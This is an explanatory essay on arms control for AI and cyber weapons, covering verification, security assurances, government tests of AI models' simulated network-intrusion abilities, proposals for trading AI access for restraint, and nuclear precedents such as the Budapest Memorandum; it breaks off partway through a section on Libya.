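# Security assurances and verification for cyber-capable weapons in AI arms control

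## What are security assurances, verification and cyber-capable weapons?

In arms control, states limit their weapons, or what they do with them, to make war less likely or less destructive. It has mostly dealt with physical weapons such as warships, missiles, nuclear warheads and poison gas. For more than two decades, governments have also discussed limits on software that breaks into computer systems. They now face artificial intelligence (AI) models that can carry out such break-ins without a human operator.

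Any arms control agreement requires a state to give up something useful. In return, the state will want verification that its rivals are complying, and security assurances, which are believable promises that nobody will take advantage of its restraint. People often discuss both as "trust", but evidence that addresses one concern may not help with the other.

### Limits, and how states check them

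Arms control can limit weapons without requiring disarmament. In *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) describe two rivals who set a ceiling above what either now owns. Both then build up to a known level, and each has less reason to fear a secret build-up by the other.

An arms control agreement can restrict a weapon at different stages of its life. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes limits on access to the underlying technology, on development and production, on the quantity a state may hold, and on use in war. For example, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but did not stop states from making and storing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans developing and possessing them, and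 it required its members to declare their stocks and destroy them under international supervision.

Different limits require different evidence. Inspectors check limits on possession at depots and limits on development at laboratories and test sites. Limits on use seem easier to verify because a breach normally leaves victims who complain, though by then the harm has happened. Such complaints are less reliable evidence after cyberattacks, because attackers can plant false trails and victims may need a long time to work out who was responsible.

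Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, then judging that evidence. The evidence can come from remote tools such as aerial photographs and seismic sensors, from exchanges of data about stocks and trade, or from inspectors who go to a site and count. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles, combined extensive data exchange with inspections at deployment sites and a permanent inspection presence at missile factories. Judging the evidence gets less attention than gathering it. If inspectors find one undeclared missile, somebody has to decide whether it indicates a clerical mistake or a hidden force, and whether it matters militarily.

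A state may also rely on its own intelligence services, without a formal inspection regime. Whatever the method, CNAS notes that the openness that would reassure a rival can also reveal weaknesses in a state's own forces. Verification also lasts only as long as it has political support. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear arms. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors soon afterwards, and verification stopped.

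Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps, such as a hotline, advance notice of an exercise or talks about military doctrine, that make a state's conduct more predictable without limiting its weapons. European states, the United States and the Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, largely to stop one side from misreading the other.

### Promises in two directions

A security assurance is a promise one state makes to another about its future conduct. The vocabulary comes from nuclear diplomacy. A negative assurance is a promise not to do something, traditionally not to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none. A positive assurance is a promise to act, traditionally to help such a state if anyone attacks or threatens it with nuclear weapons. In 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers gave both kinds of assurance to states that had renounced nuclear weapons,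 and the UN Security Council took note of them in Resolution 984.

Both ideas apply to AI and cyber operations with little change. A negative assurance might be a promise not to launch a cyberattack on another country's power grid, or not to use a lead in AI to coerce that country. A positive assurance might be a promise to help the country fend off or recover from a cyberattack.

A state that forgoes a technology with large civilian uses gives up more than safety from attack. It may also fall behind in medicine, industry and science, and others may write the rules without it. An assurance of inclusion is a promise that a state which holds back will still get access to AI's benefits and a say in how AI is governed. The nearest precedent for the promise of access is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Reinhold and Reuter describe the treaty's third pillar, alongside non-proliferation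 and disarmament, as the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to benefit from international cooperation in doing so.

Both sides of the bargain make promises. Suppose a smaller state agrees not to train AI models above a certain size. This is restraint, which means choosing not to develop, deploy or use a capability that one has or could have. In return, the stronger state, which keeps its own models, promises to give the smaller state access to the benefits and not to exploit the gap this leaves between them.

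Compliance is largely a matter of present fact, such as whether the smaller state has an undeclared data centre, and inspectors can at least look for one. The promise not to exploit concerns what the stronger state will do later, perhaps under another government and with a longer lead, and no inspection today can observe that. Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a commitment problem, because it is hard to believe a promise whose maker may later gain from breaking it. Access falls between the two, since the smaller state can check every month that the service still works but can't check that it will work next year.

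The costs of being wrong differ as well. If the smaller state cheats, the stronger one probably loses part of its lead. If the stronger state cheats, the smaller one may have no means left with which to object. (Real bargains would be messier than this. Two leading powers might each hold back in some respects, and each would then be making both kinds of promise at once.)

### What makes software a weapon

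As a working definition, a cyber weapon is software built or used to damage, disrupt or break into computer systems. It usually depends on a flaw, which is a mistake in a program or in how it was set up. An exploit is code or a technique that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner did not intend. A working exploit gives the attacker access to the target system. The attacker can then run a payload, the part that copies data, deletes it or changes how a machine behaves. In *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, Tsagourias and Biggio (2022) add self-propagation to these functions and warn that the functions are extremely hard to separate in real malware (hostile software), since all of them can rest on the same underlying technology.

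Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, is the standard example. It covertly changed settings in the control system of a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, wrecking machinery by altering its rotation speed. *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2022) attributes it to the United States and Israel. Its makers tailored it closely to its target, and it deactivated itself on computers without the right industrial software.

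Cyber weapons can lose much of their value once defenders discover how they work. The most prized exploits use zero-days, flaws that the public and the software's maker do not yet know about. Once an attacker has used one, defenders can study the attack, find the flaw and repair it, which is why Reinhold and Reuter's 2024 chapter uses the term "one-shot weapon". The term is slightly overstated, because an exploit keeps some value until people install the repair. For years, the US National Security Agency kept secret a flaw in Microsoft's Windows and an exploit for it named EternalBlue. The exploit leaked, and in 2017 it drove the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, which did enormous commercial damage even though Microsoft had issued a fix before either began. An exploit's owner still has strong reason to hide it from everyone, including inspectors.

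Governments have not agreed on what counts as a cyber weapon. One approach is to define the term by effects. The Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts that binds no government, reserves it for cyber tools designed or used to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Tsagourias and Biggio read the manual as treating a loss of function as damage only if someone has to replace components or reinstall the system. On their reading, the manual's definition covers Stuxnet but not Shamoon, a virus that in 2012 deleted data from more than 30,000 workstations at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. They find this too narrow and propose a definition that also includes software meant to neutralise or incapacitate its target without breaking anything.

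Reinhold and Reuter are more concerned about a problem that widening the list of effects doesn't solve. Some definitions depend on the target, purpose and damage of a particular incident, so nobody can apply them until after the attack. That may be good enough for a court, but an arms control agreement has to specify in advance what it forbids.

The alternative is to define these weapons by what they do. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (now 42) that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. The entry covers software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat protective measures and that also extracts data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. An official can apply that test before anyone launches an attack. But companies testing their own defences use tools that do the same things, and each member state decides for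 itself how to apply the rule.

### AI models that can do the attacker's work

The term "cyber-capable weapon" covers both dedicated cyber weapons built for attack, such as Stuxnet and Shamoon, and AI systems able to carry out offensive cyber operations. Developers train general AI models to write code, analyse documents and answer questions, and a model that becomes good enough at programming also becomes good at finding flaws in programs. Repairing a flaw disables the exploit that depended on it, but the model that found the flaw is unaffected, and its user can direct it to look for another. Nobody can tell from the model alone how dangerous it is in practice, because that depends heavily on its safeguards (the training and monitoring that lead it to refuse harmful requests), and a developer can switch many of these off.

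Until recently, most claims about this second class were forecasts. The best public measurements now come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, became the first model to complete the test. It finished all 32 steps in three of AISI's ten runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

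Results improved within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulated network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos also solved a second simulated network, which no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-run company.

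The same publication tracks a broader measure, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI would not say whether this marked a new, faster pace. Its caution is justified, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks are too short to measure the model's limit.

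On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could enable, and Critical is a level above "High", where its earlier models stood. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or devise and execute a novel attack on hardened targets from end to end, given only a broad goal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later with strengthened protections against misuse (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

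Outside evidence followed on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the models built or repaired their own tools during the runs. This differs from what Reinhold and Reuter expected in 2022, which was that developers would add AI to cyber tools as a component.

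The December test has limits because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also suggested the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

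How quickly the capability spreads may matter as much for arms control as how advanced it becomes. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. AISI found that one such open model, GLM-5.2, got as far on The Last Ones as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier, though another open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did worse. Help Net Security reports that Haigh estimates open models generally lag closed ones by four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. CNAS argues that arms control becomes harder when it needs cooperation from more states. A freely downloadable model with Astra's abilities would greatly increase the number of states whose cooperation is needed, and would also reach many non-state users.

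## What could a state be offered in return for restraint in AI?

Most proposals for an AI bargain borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of civilian nuclear technology for restraint. An AI version would be harder to arrange, because the chips and models that help a country's hospitals can also help its hackers. Whether the bargain works also depends largely on how easily the supplier can take the reward back.

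### The nuclear bargain

The treaty lets five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons for now. It obliges them to pursue disarmament but sets no deadline. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also helps countries use nuclear technology. In return, Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

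A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A supplier can stop deliveries without leaving the treaty, but it can't take back what it has taught engineers.

The first US-Soviet draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not offer countries civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how that offer was added. By the end of 1966, the two superpowers had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. The countries they wanted to keep from getting the bomb objected, including several that US intelligence had judged able to build one within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968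 with guarantees on civilian technology added.

The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a bargain, because the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced weapons and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise was essential to winning support for the treaty, whatever the United States intended. Swango's own account supports them, since it records that both non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies demanded something in exchange.

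Offering civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint has had mixed results. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but alliances also account for some of that restraint. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of them also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 led most major suppliers to require non-proliferation commitments before providing civilian technology. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of getting this technology then persuaded some states to join the treaty. Civilian help seems to have drawn states into the treaty while also making some of them more capable of breaking it.

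### When sharing prevents a race

Stafford and Trager then use a mathematical model to examine whether a similar trade could hold in AI. The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both. Any discovery at the frontier might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every period. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.

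Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and each state goes back to pursuing its own interest. No court enforces the deal, but the laggard complies because it gets tested knowledge without paying for research, and the leader complies because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first and suffers fewer accidents.

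Whether both sides prefer the deal depends on the size of the gap. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. If only the leader does research, the race therefore lasts 25 periods on average. Research costs 1 per period. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state if both have it. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

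If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share, because it would probably win anyway and each discovery it shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 per period. The deal holds only when the gap is exactly two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. When they reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer has enough to fear from a race.

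Other assumptions lead to different outcomes. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race without being offered anything. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share even with a distant laggard, just to keep it from experimenting. If ordinary discoveries are very valuable, the two states race whatever the gap between them, and commercial demand for AI could make discoveries that valuable.

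Sharing can also cause the race it was supposed to prevent. In the numerical case, a leader that shared enough to shrink the gap from two discoveries to one would give the laggard a reason to start racing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), another GovAI paper, warns of the same effect and adds that more competitors at the frontier may increase the pressure to skimp on safety testing.

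Paying the laggard to stay out can fail because payments don't add to its knowledge, so the gap keeps growing. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it reaches that point. A leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying earlier still. This reasoning carries back to the start, so neither side agrees to the deal. The same problem matters for several of the offers below. Stafford and Trager find that payments fail in this way when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. Under some other conditions, payments work and technology sharing doesn't. They mention letting the laggard use the technology without learning how it works, but don't model it. Such access would probably fail in the same way as payments, unless the laggard learned enough from using the technology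 to keep up.

The deal can sometimes work without good monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can research in secret, but for some parameter values it chooses not to because its chance of winning is too small to justify it. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. The laggard can't tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is cheating, so this version of the deal can collapse through bad luck.

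The model is of limited use for security assurances because it includes no moves after the breakthrough. The laggard has agreed to lose, and nothing in the deal restricts what the winner does next. Stafford and Trager's result helps explain why a state might accept technology in return for restraint during the race, but not why that state should feel safe afterwards.

### What a supplier could offer

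The possible rewards differ in how easily the supplier can withdraw them and in how much they would help the recipient attack others.

| Offer | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Does it add to offensive capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | It can stop new deliveries; chips already delivered keep working unless they have a remote switch | Yes, since the owner can train or run any model on them |
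| Computing time in the supplier's data centres | Yes, at once | Somewhat, though the provider can screen large jobs |
| Monitored access to models | Yes, at once or by degrading the service | Somewhat, depending on the safeguards |
| Money | Future payments only | Indirectly, since it can buy anything |
| Defensive cyber tools | It can stop updates and hosted services; repairs already made remain | Little for repairs, much for a model that searches for flaws |
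| Security guarantees | Yes, possibly at the moment of need | Not directly |
| Votes or seats | Hard under a protective charter, though the supplier may leave or ignore the body | Not directly |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a bargain based on access to AI chips. States would first regulate the largest training runs on their own territory. An international AI agency would then set common safeguards and check that states apply them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the countries that make the most advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that pass the checks. A state that failed could regain access by complying. The precedent is Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to states that don't meet IAEA safeguards.

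Belfield thinks a small group could run such a scheme, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain, and one to three companies carry out many of its steps. He also argues that states can't get around it by stockpiling chips, since new chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months.

That argument is strongest for a state that wants to train leading models. A state that only wants to run an existing model against foreign networks could manage with older chips, since the simulated break-ins that AISI measured cost a few hundred dollars each. Belfield discusses a stronger control, in which a chip slows down or stops unless another party keeps renewing a signed permission. The supplier could then disable chips it had already delivered. But the buyer would be running its ministries and hospitals on machines that a foreign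 government could switch off, so it might reasonably question whether the deal gave an assurance to it or to the supplier.

Suppliers keep more control by selling access to a model as a service. Customers send requests through an API (a software connection) to a model on the supplier's computers, so the supplier keeps the weights, can limit how far customers modify the model and can refuse harmful requests. If the supplier publishes the weights instead, it can never recall the model, so the recipient cannot lose it.

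Money is the most flexible reward, and Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to provide it. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends. But governments have a discouraging record on aid. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income.

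Defensive cyber tools have an advantage over the other offers because they also protect the supplier. Dennis and colleagues point out that attacks can spread across borders, and compare such tools to the satellite-tracking data that the United States shares even with China to prevent collisions. A supplier that benefits from sharing the tools has less reason to withdraw them. But a model that can find flaws for repair can also find them for attack. The supplier could run the model itself and share only the repairs, but the recipient would then have to show a foreign government the code that runs its critical systems.

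Security guarantees require little of the state that gives them until it has to honor them, and they have a mixed record of protecting states that gave up weapons. Still, they were part of what non-nuclear states received in return for restraint in the 1960s, along with civilian technology. The other offers seem unlikely to replace them, since cheap access to a model doesn't protect a country from the government that provides it.

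### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A country can receive much of AI's value without having any control over AI. A country that gets a tenth of the profits from a foreign model still can't stop the model's owner from training a more dangerous one or ending the payments. Sharing power would give the country either a right that the owner can't override alone, such as a vote on large training runs, or a capability of its own that works without the owner's permission.

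Dennis and colleagues include "Sharing Governance" among their options, but many countries now have little part in AI governance. Only the G7 countries belonged to all of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and 118 countries belonged to none. If a governing body only advises, or if the leading state can leave with its data centres and model weights, a seat gives the other members little more than a right to be heard.

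Another approach is for the leading states to hold back too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans at everything. MIRI, a US non-profit, believes such AI would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training some models already in use, such as DeepSeek-R1, took more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

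Members of the coalition could keep using existing AI applications that it considers safe, but they would have to house any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities. Reluctant states might be offered security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions to follow if those incentives failed. But a weaker state would gain most if the leaders stopped pulling ahead, which subsidised access cannot achieve.

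The proposal spreads restraint more evenly than power. Its executive council would begin with the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues say reflects geopolitical reality and keeps decisions quick. Other states would be trusting the two countries most able to change the rules. A halt also leaves existing abilities in place, so the parties would have to decide whether a model that can already break into networks is safe enough to keep running.

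The remaining route is for weaker states to develop advanced AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, focuses on "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and infrastructure but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. (The memo's Adrien Abecassis and MIRI's David Abecassis are different people.) It proposes that these countries pool computing power, researchers and data in a joint project with a few core sites, shared governance and guaranteed access for members.

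The memo leaves open whether members would license the models, use them through a central operator or release them publicly. If every member holds the weights, no partner can cut another off, but every member also gets any offensive abilities the model has. A central operator makes misuse easier to prevent, but gives its host country some of the leverage that the project was meant to escape.

### A middle power's choice

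A middle power might have to choose between building its own models and giving up its programme in return for access to a foreign one. Abecassis and colleagues describe this as a choice between dependency and weakness. Adopting foreign models exposes a state to data theft, worse service or a complete cut-off, but a state that avoids them falls behind. Building alone is expensive. Their projections, which they flag as unreliable, put the cost of the leading computing cluster at $3 billion in 2025 and about $21 billion in 2028.

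In an invented example, the country's own programme costs $20 billion a year and produces a second-rate model worth $30 billion a year to its economy, a net gain of $10 billion. Foreign access costs $10 billion a year and is worth $40 billion, a net gain of $30 billion. If the supplier cuts off access, the country gets nothing for the rest of the decade. It also suffers $50 billion of disruption because it has rebuilt its public services around the foreign model.

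The country could also keep a reserve (some chips, a research team and a downloadable model) for $4 billion a year. If the supplier then cut it off, disruption would cost only $20 billion. We also assume, generously, that its own programme would start at once. The table gives net gains over ten years, in billions of dollars. The last column shows the most the country would concede, halfway through, to avoid losing access.

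| Choice | Access lasts ten years | Cut-off after five years | Most it would concede at year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own programme | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Foreign access, no reserve | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Foreign access with a reserve | 260 | 160 | 100 |

Foreign access without a reserve beats the country's own programme if the access lasts more than five years. But the last column may matter more than the other two, because the supplier can benefit without cutting anyone off. At year five, the country would gain $150 billion from continued access and lose $50 billion from a cut-off, so it would give up anything worth less than $200 billion to keep access. That could mean a trade concession, a vote at the UN or silence about a cyberattack. The reserve costs $40 billion over the decade if access is never cut off, but it halves the supplier's leverage.

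The supplier may not want to allow a reserve, since a team and a cluster that could restart a programme after a cut-off could also restart it in breach of the agreement. Stafford and Trager's analysis suggests that the supplier should allow some reserve anyway, because the laggard's ability to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep to the agreement. The two sides would have to bargain over the reserve's size and how closely inspectors may watch it.

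A joint project would improve these figures. If five similar countries shared the $20 billion annual cost of the programme, each would pay $4 billion a year for the same model, worth $30 billion a year to each of them, and would gain a net $260 billion over the decade. No foreign supplier could cut off their access. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that such a partnership is the only way to combine frontier models, sovereignty and an affordable price.

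That claim is too strong. By the memo's own figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and the EU about 5%. The memo also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that total includes people who have already moved to those two. And the project would need American chips, according to the memo's own notes, so its members would still depend on Washington for hardware. A better argument for the project is that even partial success would give its members a fallback, which the example suggests is worth paying for.

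### Objections and replies

Poorer countries have the most reason to object that such a deal would make them dependent on the supplier. Dennis and colleagues accept that a supplier could renege and leave a recipient worse off than if it had never signed. They also describe a more cynical version, in which leading states restrict a technology that would have spread through the market anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. They propose accountability mechanisms and a role for recipients in designing the scheme. Those would help, but a reserve or a second supplier would probably help more, because neither relies on the first supplier's goodwill.

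Others worry that the rewards themselves will spread dangerous capabilities, as civilian nuclear help may have done. Suppliers can respond by keeping models behind an API and screening large computing jobs. They can also start with goods that have few military uses. Dennis and colleagues recommend internet infrastructure and narrow tools for health or farming. But the safest goods are also weak inducements, since a government is unlikely to give up a frontier programme in return for them.

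A bargain might also reward threats. In the Goldilocks case, the leader shares only with a laggard close enough to be dangerous, so harmless states get nothing, and a state that expects negotiations has a reason to start a programme first. The remedy is to offer the same terms to every state that accepts the limits, including those that never had a programme, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with civilian technology. The leader gives up more this way, but it could still benefit if accidents or attacks elsewhere would hurt it. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares even with a distant laggard under this condition.

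Unequal membership may be the hardest problem to fix, because it is part of the design. Belfield expects critics to object that his chip agreement, like the nuclear treaty, divides states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not. He replies that US export controls already deny chips to many buyers, China above all, and that his agreement would at least offer them a way to regain access. That is a fair defence when compared with the status quo, but it will not persuade a state that considers the export controls illegitimate. Belfield also thinks the agency behind the agreement would more likely consist of US allies, without China. It could then reward restraint by friendly and middle powers, but it would have nothing to offer China, the rival whose restraint Washington most wants.

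## What happened when states gave up weapons in return for promises?

Most evidence about security assurances comes from nuclear diplomacy, which Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, calls the only policy area in which states have used them widely. He also considers it a hard test, because a government deciding whether to forgo nuclear weapons faces the highest possible security stakes. In the best-known cases, the state that gave something up fared badly. Russia invaded Ukraine, Western aircraft helped overthrow Libya's ruler, and the United States withdrew from its nuclear deal with Iran.

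These three states had received quite different promises. An assurance can persuade a state to disarm and then fail to protect it, so it also helps to judge persuasion and protection separately.

### Promises to every non-nuclear state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no security assurances. John Simpson of the University of Southampton told a workshop that states without nuclear weapons had asked for them, but that negotiators couldn't agree on the wording (Knopf 2009, *Security Assurances and Nonproliferation*). The nuclear powers made their promises outside the treaty instead.

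In June 1968 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 255 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The Council recognised that it would have to act immediately if anyone attacked a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons or threatened to. It also welcomed the stated intention of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to provide or support immediate assistance to any treaty member in that position. But each of the three could veto the Council's response, even if it was the attacker. None of them promised in the resolution not to use nuclear weapons against such states.

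By April 1995, when the UN Security Council passed Resolution 984, all five recognised nuclear powers had promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. China's promise was unconditional, but the other four made an exception for any non-nuclear state that, in association or alliance with a nuclear-armed state, attacked them or their allies.

The nuclear powers have generally treated these statements as political commitments, although some lawyers argue that a public declaration can bind the state that makes it. Non-nuclear states still want a treaty, and NTI's *Proposed Internationally Legally Binding Negative Security Assurances* lists the subject as a permanent agenda item at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva. Some states have obtained stronger promises through regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, since nuclear powers can ratify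 protocols to those treaties.

International inspectors check whether states without nuclear weapons keep their commitments, but there is no equivalent check on the nuclear powers' promises. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an earlier version of the IAEA's inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. Even so, every weapons programme it missed became known or ended before producing a weapon.

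Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the central promise has held. But the promise probably deserves little credit, because the United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons in the Korean War, long before it had made any such promise. Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, surveyed nearly all the countries that had considered or completed a nuclear weapons programme and presented his results at the same workshop. He concluded that defence pacts with a nuclear-armed ally had dissuaded states from building weapons, while vague or multilateral promises of help, and promises not to attack, had made little difference.

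### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had more nuclear weapons on their territory than Britain, France and China combined, according to Hoffman, in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*. Moscow kept operational control of the weapons. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, the three countries each struck the same bargain with Russia, the United States and Britain. In Ukraine's memorandum, the three powers made six commitments:

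1. to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. to refrain from threatening or using force against its territorial integrity or political independence, and never to use their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
3. to refrain from economic coercion aimed at subordinating Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests;
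4. to seek immediate Security Council action to assist Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression, or the object of a threat of aggression, in which nuclear weapons are used;
5. not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, with the same exception as in the 1995 statements;
6. to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum did not commit the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine, though people often claim it did. The fourth commitment comes closest, but it applies only to aggression involving nuclear weapons, and it obliges the signatories to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The memorandum's wording has probably added to the confusion. American negotiators insisted on "assurances" in the English text because they associated "guarantees" with military alliances, but the Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that usually translate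 as "guarantees".

The memorandum took effect on signature. The US Senate never ratified it, and it contains no penalties. Ukraine regards it as legally binding, while American officials have described it as a political commitment. This dispute matters less because the UN Charter already prohibited Russia from attacking Ukraine, and Russia signed and ratified a 1997 friendship treaty that recognised Ukraine's existing borders. A more binding memorandum would have added another legal obligation to those Russia broke.

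Ukraine's side of the bargain was easy to check. The last warheads left for Russia by June 1996, and American inspectors could verify the destruction of missiles and silos under the START arms reduction treaty.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When Ukraine asked for the promised consultations in March 2014, American and British ministers attended but Russia's foreign minister did not. Russia later claimed that the memorandum only obliged it not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which the first three commitments contradict. In February 2022 it vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the invasion. The United States and Britain have sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, which is more than either had promised.

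The memorandum's security assurances helped get nuclear warheads out of Ukraine but failed to protect the country afterwards. Sherman Garnett, who studied the case for Knopf's workshop, found that the assurances played a major role in persuading Ukraine to disarm, though only in combination with diplomatic engagement and economic help. Hoffman thinks the memorandum's collapse should end the use of security assurances in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but that goes too far given their role in Ukraine's disarmament.

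Belarus and Kazakhstan got the same promises as Ukraine on the same day, and Russia has invaded neither. Both stayed on good terms with Moscow, so this doesn't show that the promises protected them. Together, the three cases suggest that the promises had little effect on Russia's behaviour. Ukraine would not necessarily have been safer if it had kept the warheads, because it would first have had to gain control of them and then maintain them, against the opposition of both Moscow and Washington.

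### Libya

Libya made its bargain under coercion. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) centers on "coercive assurance", a promise not to carry out a threat if the target complies. This is narrower than a general promise of peaceful intentions, because the state making it is openly threatening the other one. Pauly argues that whatever a state does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable, and that a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in.

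In the 1990s, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes but concealed parts of their history. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to defy the inspectors.
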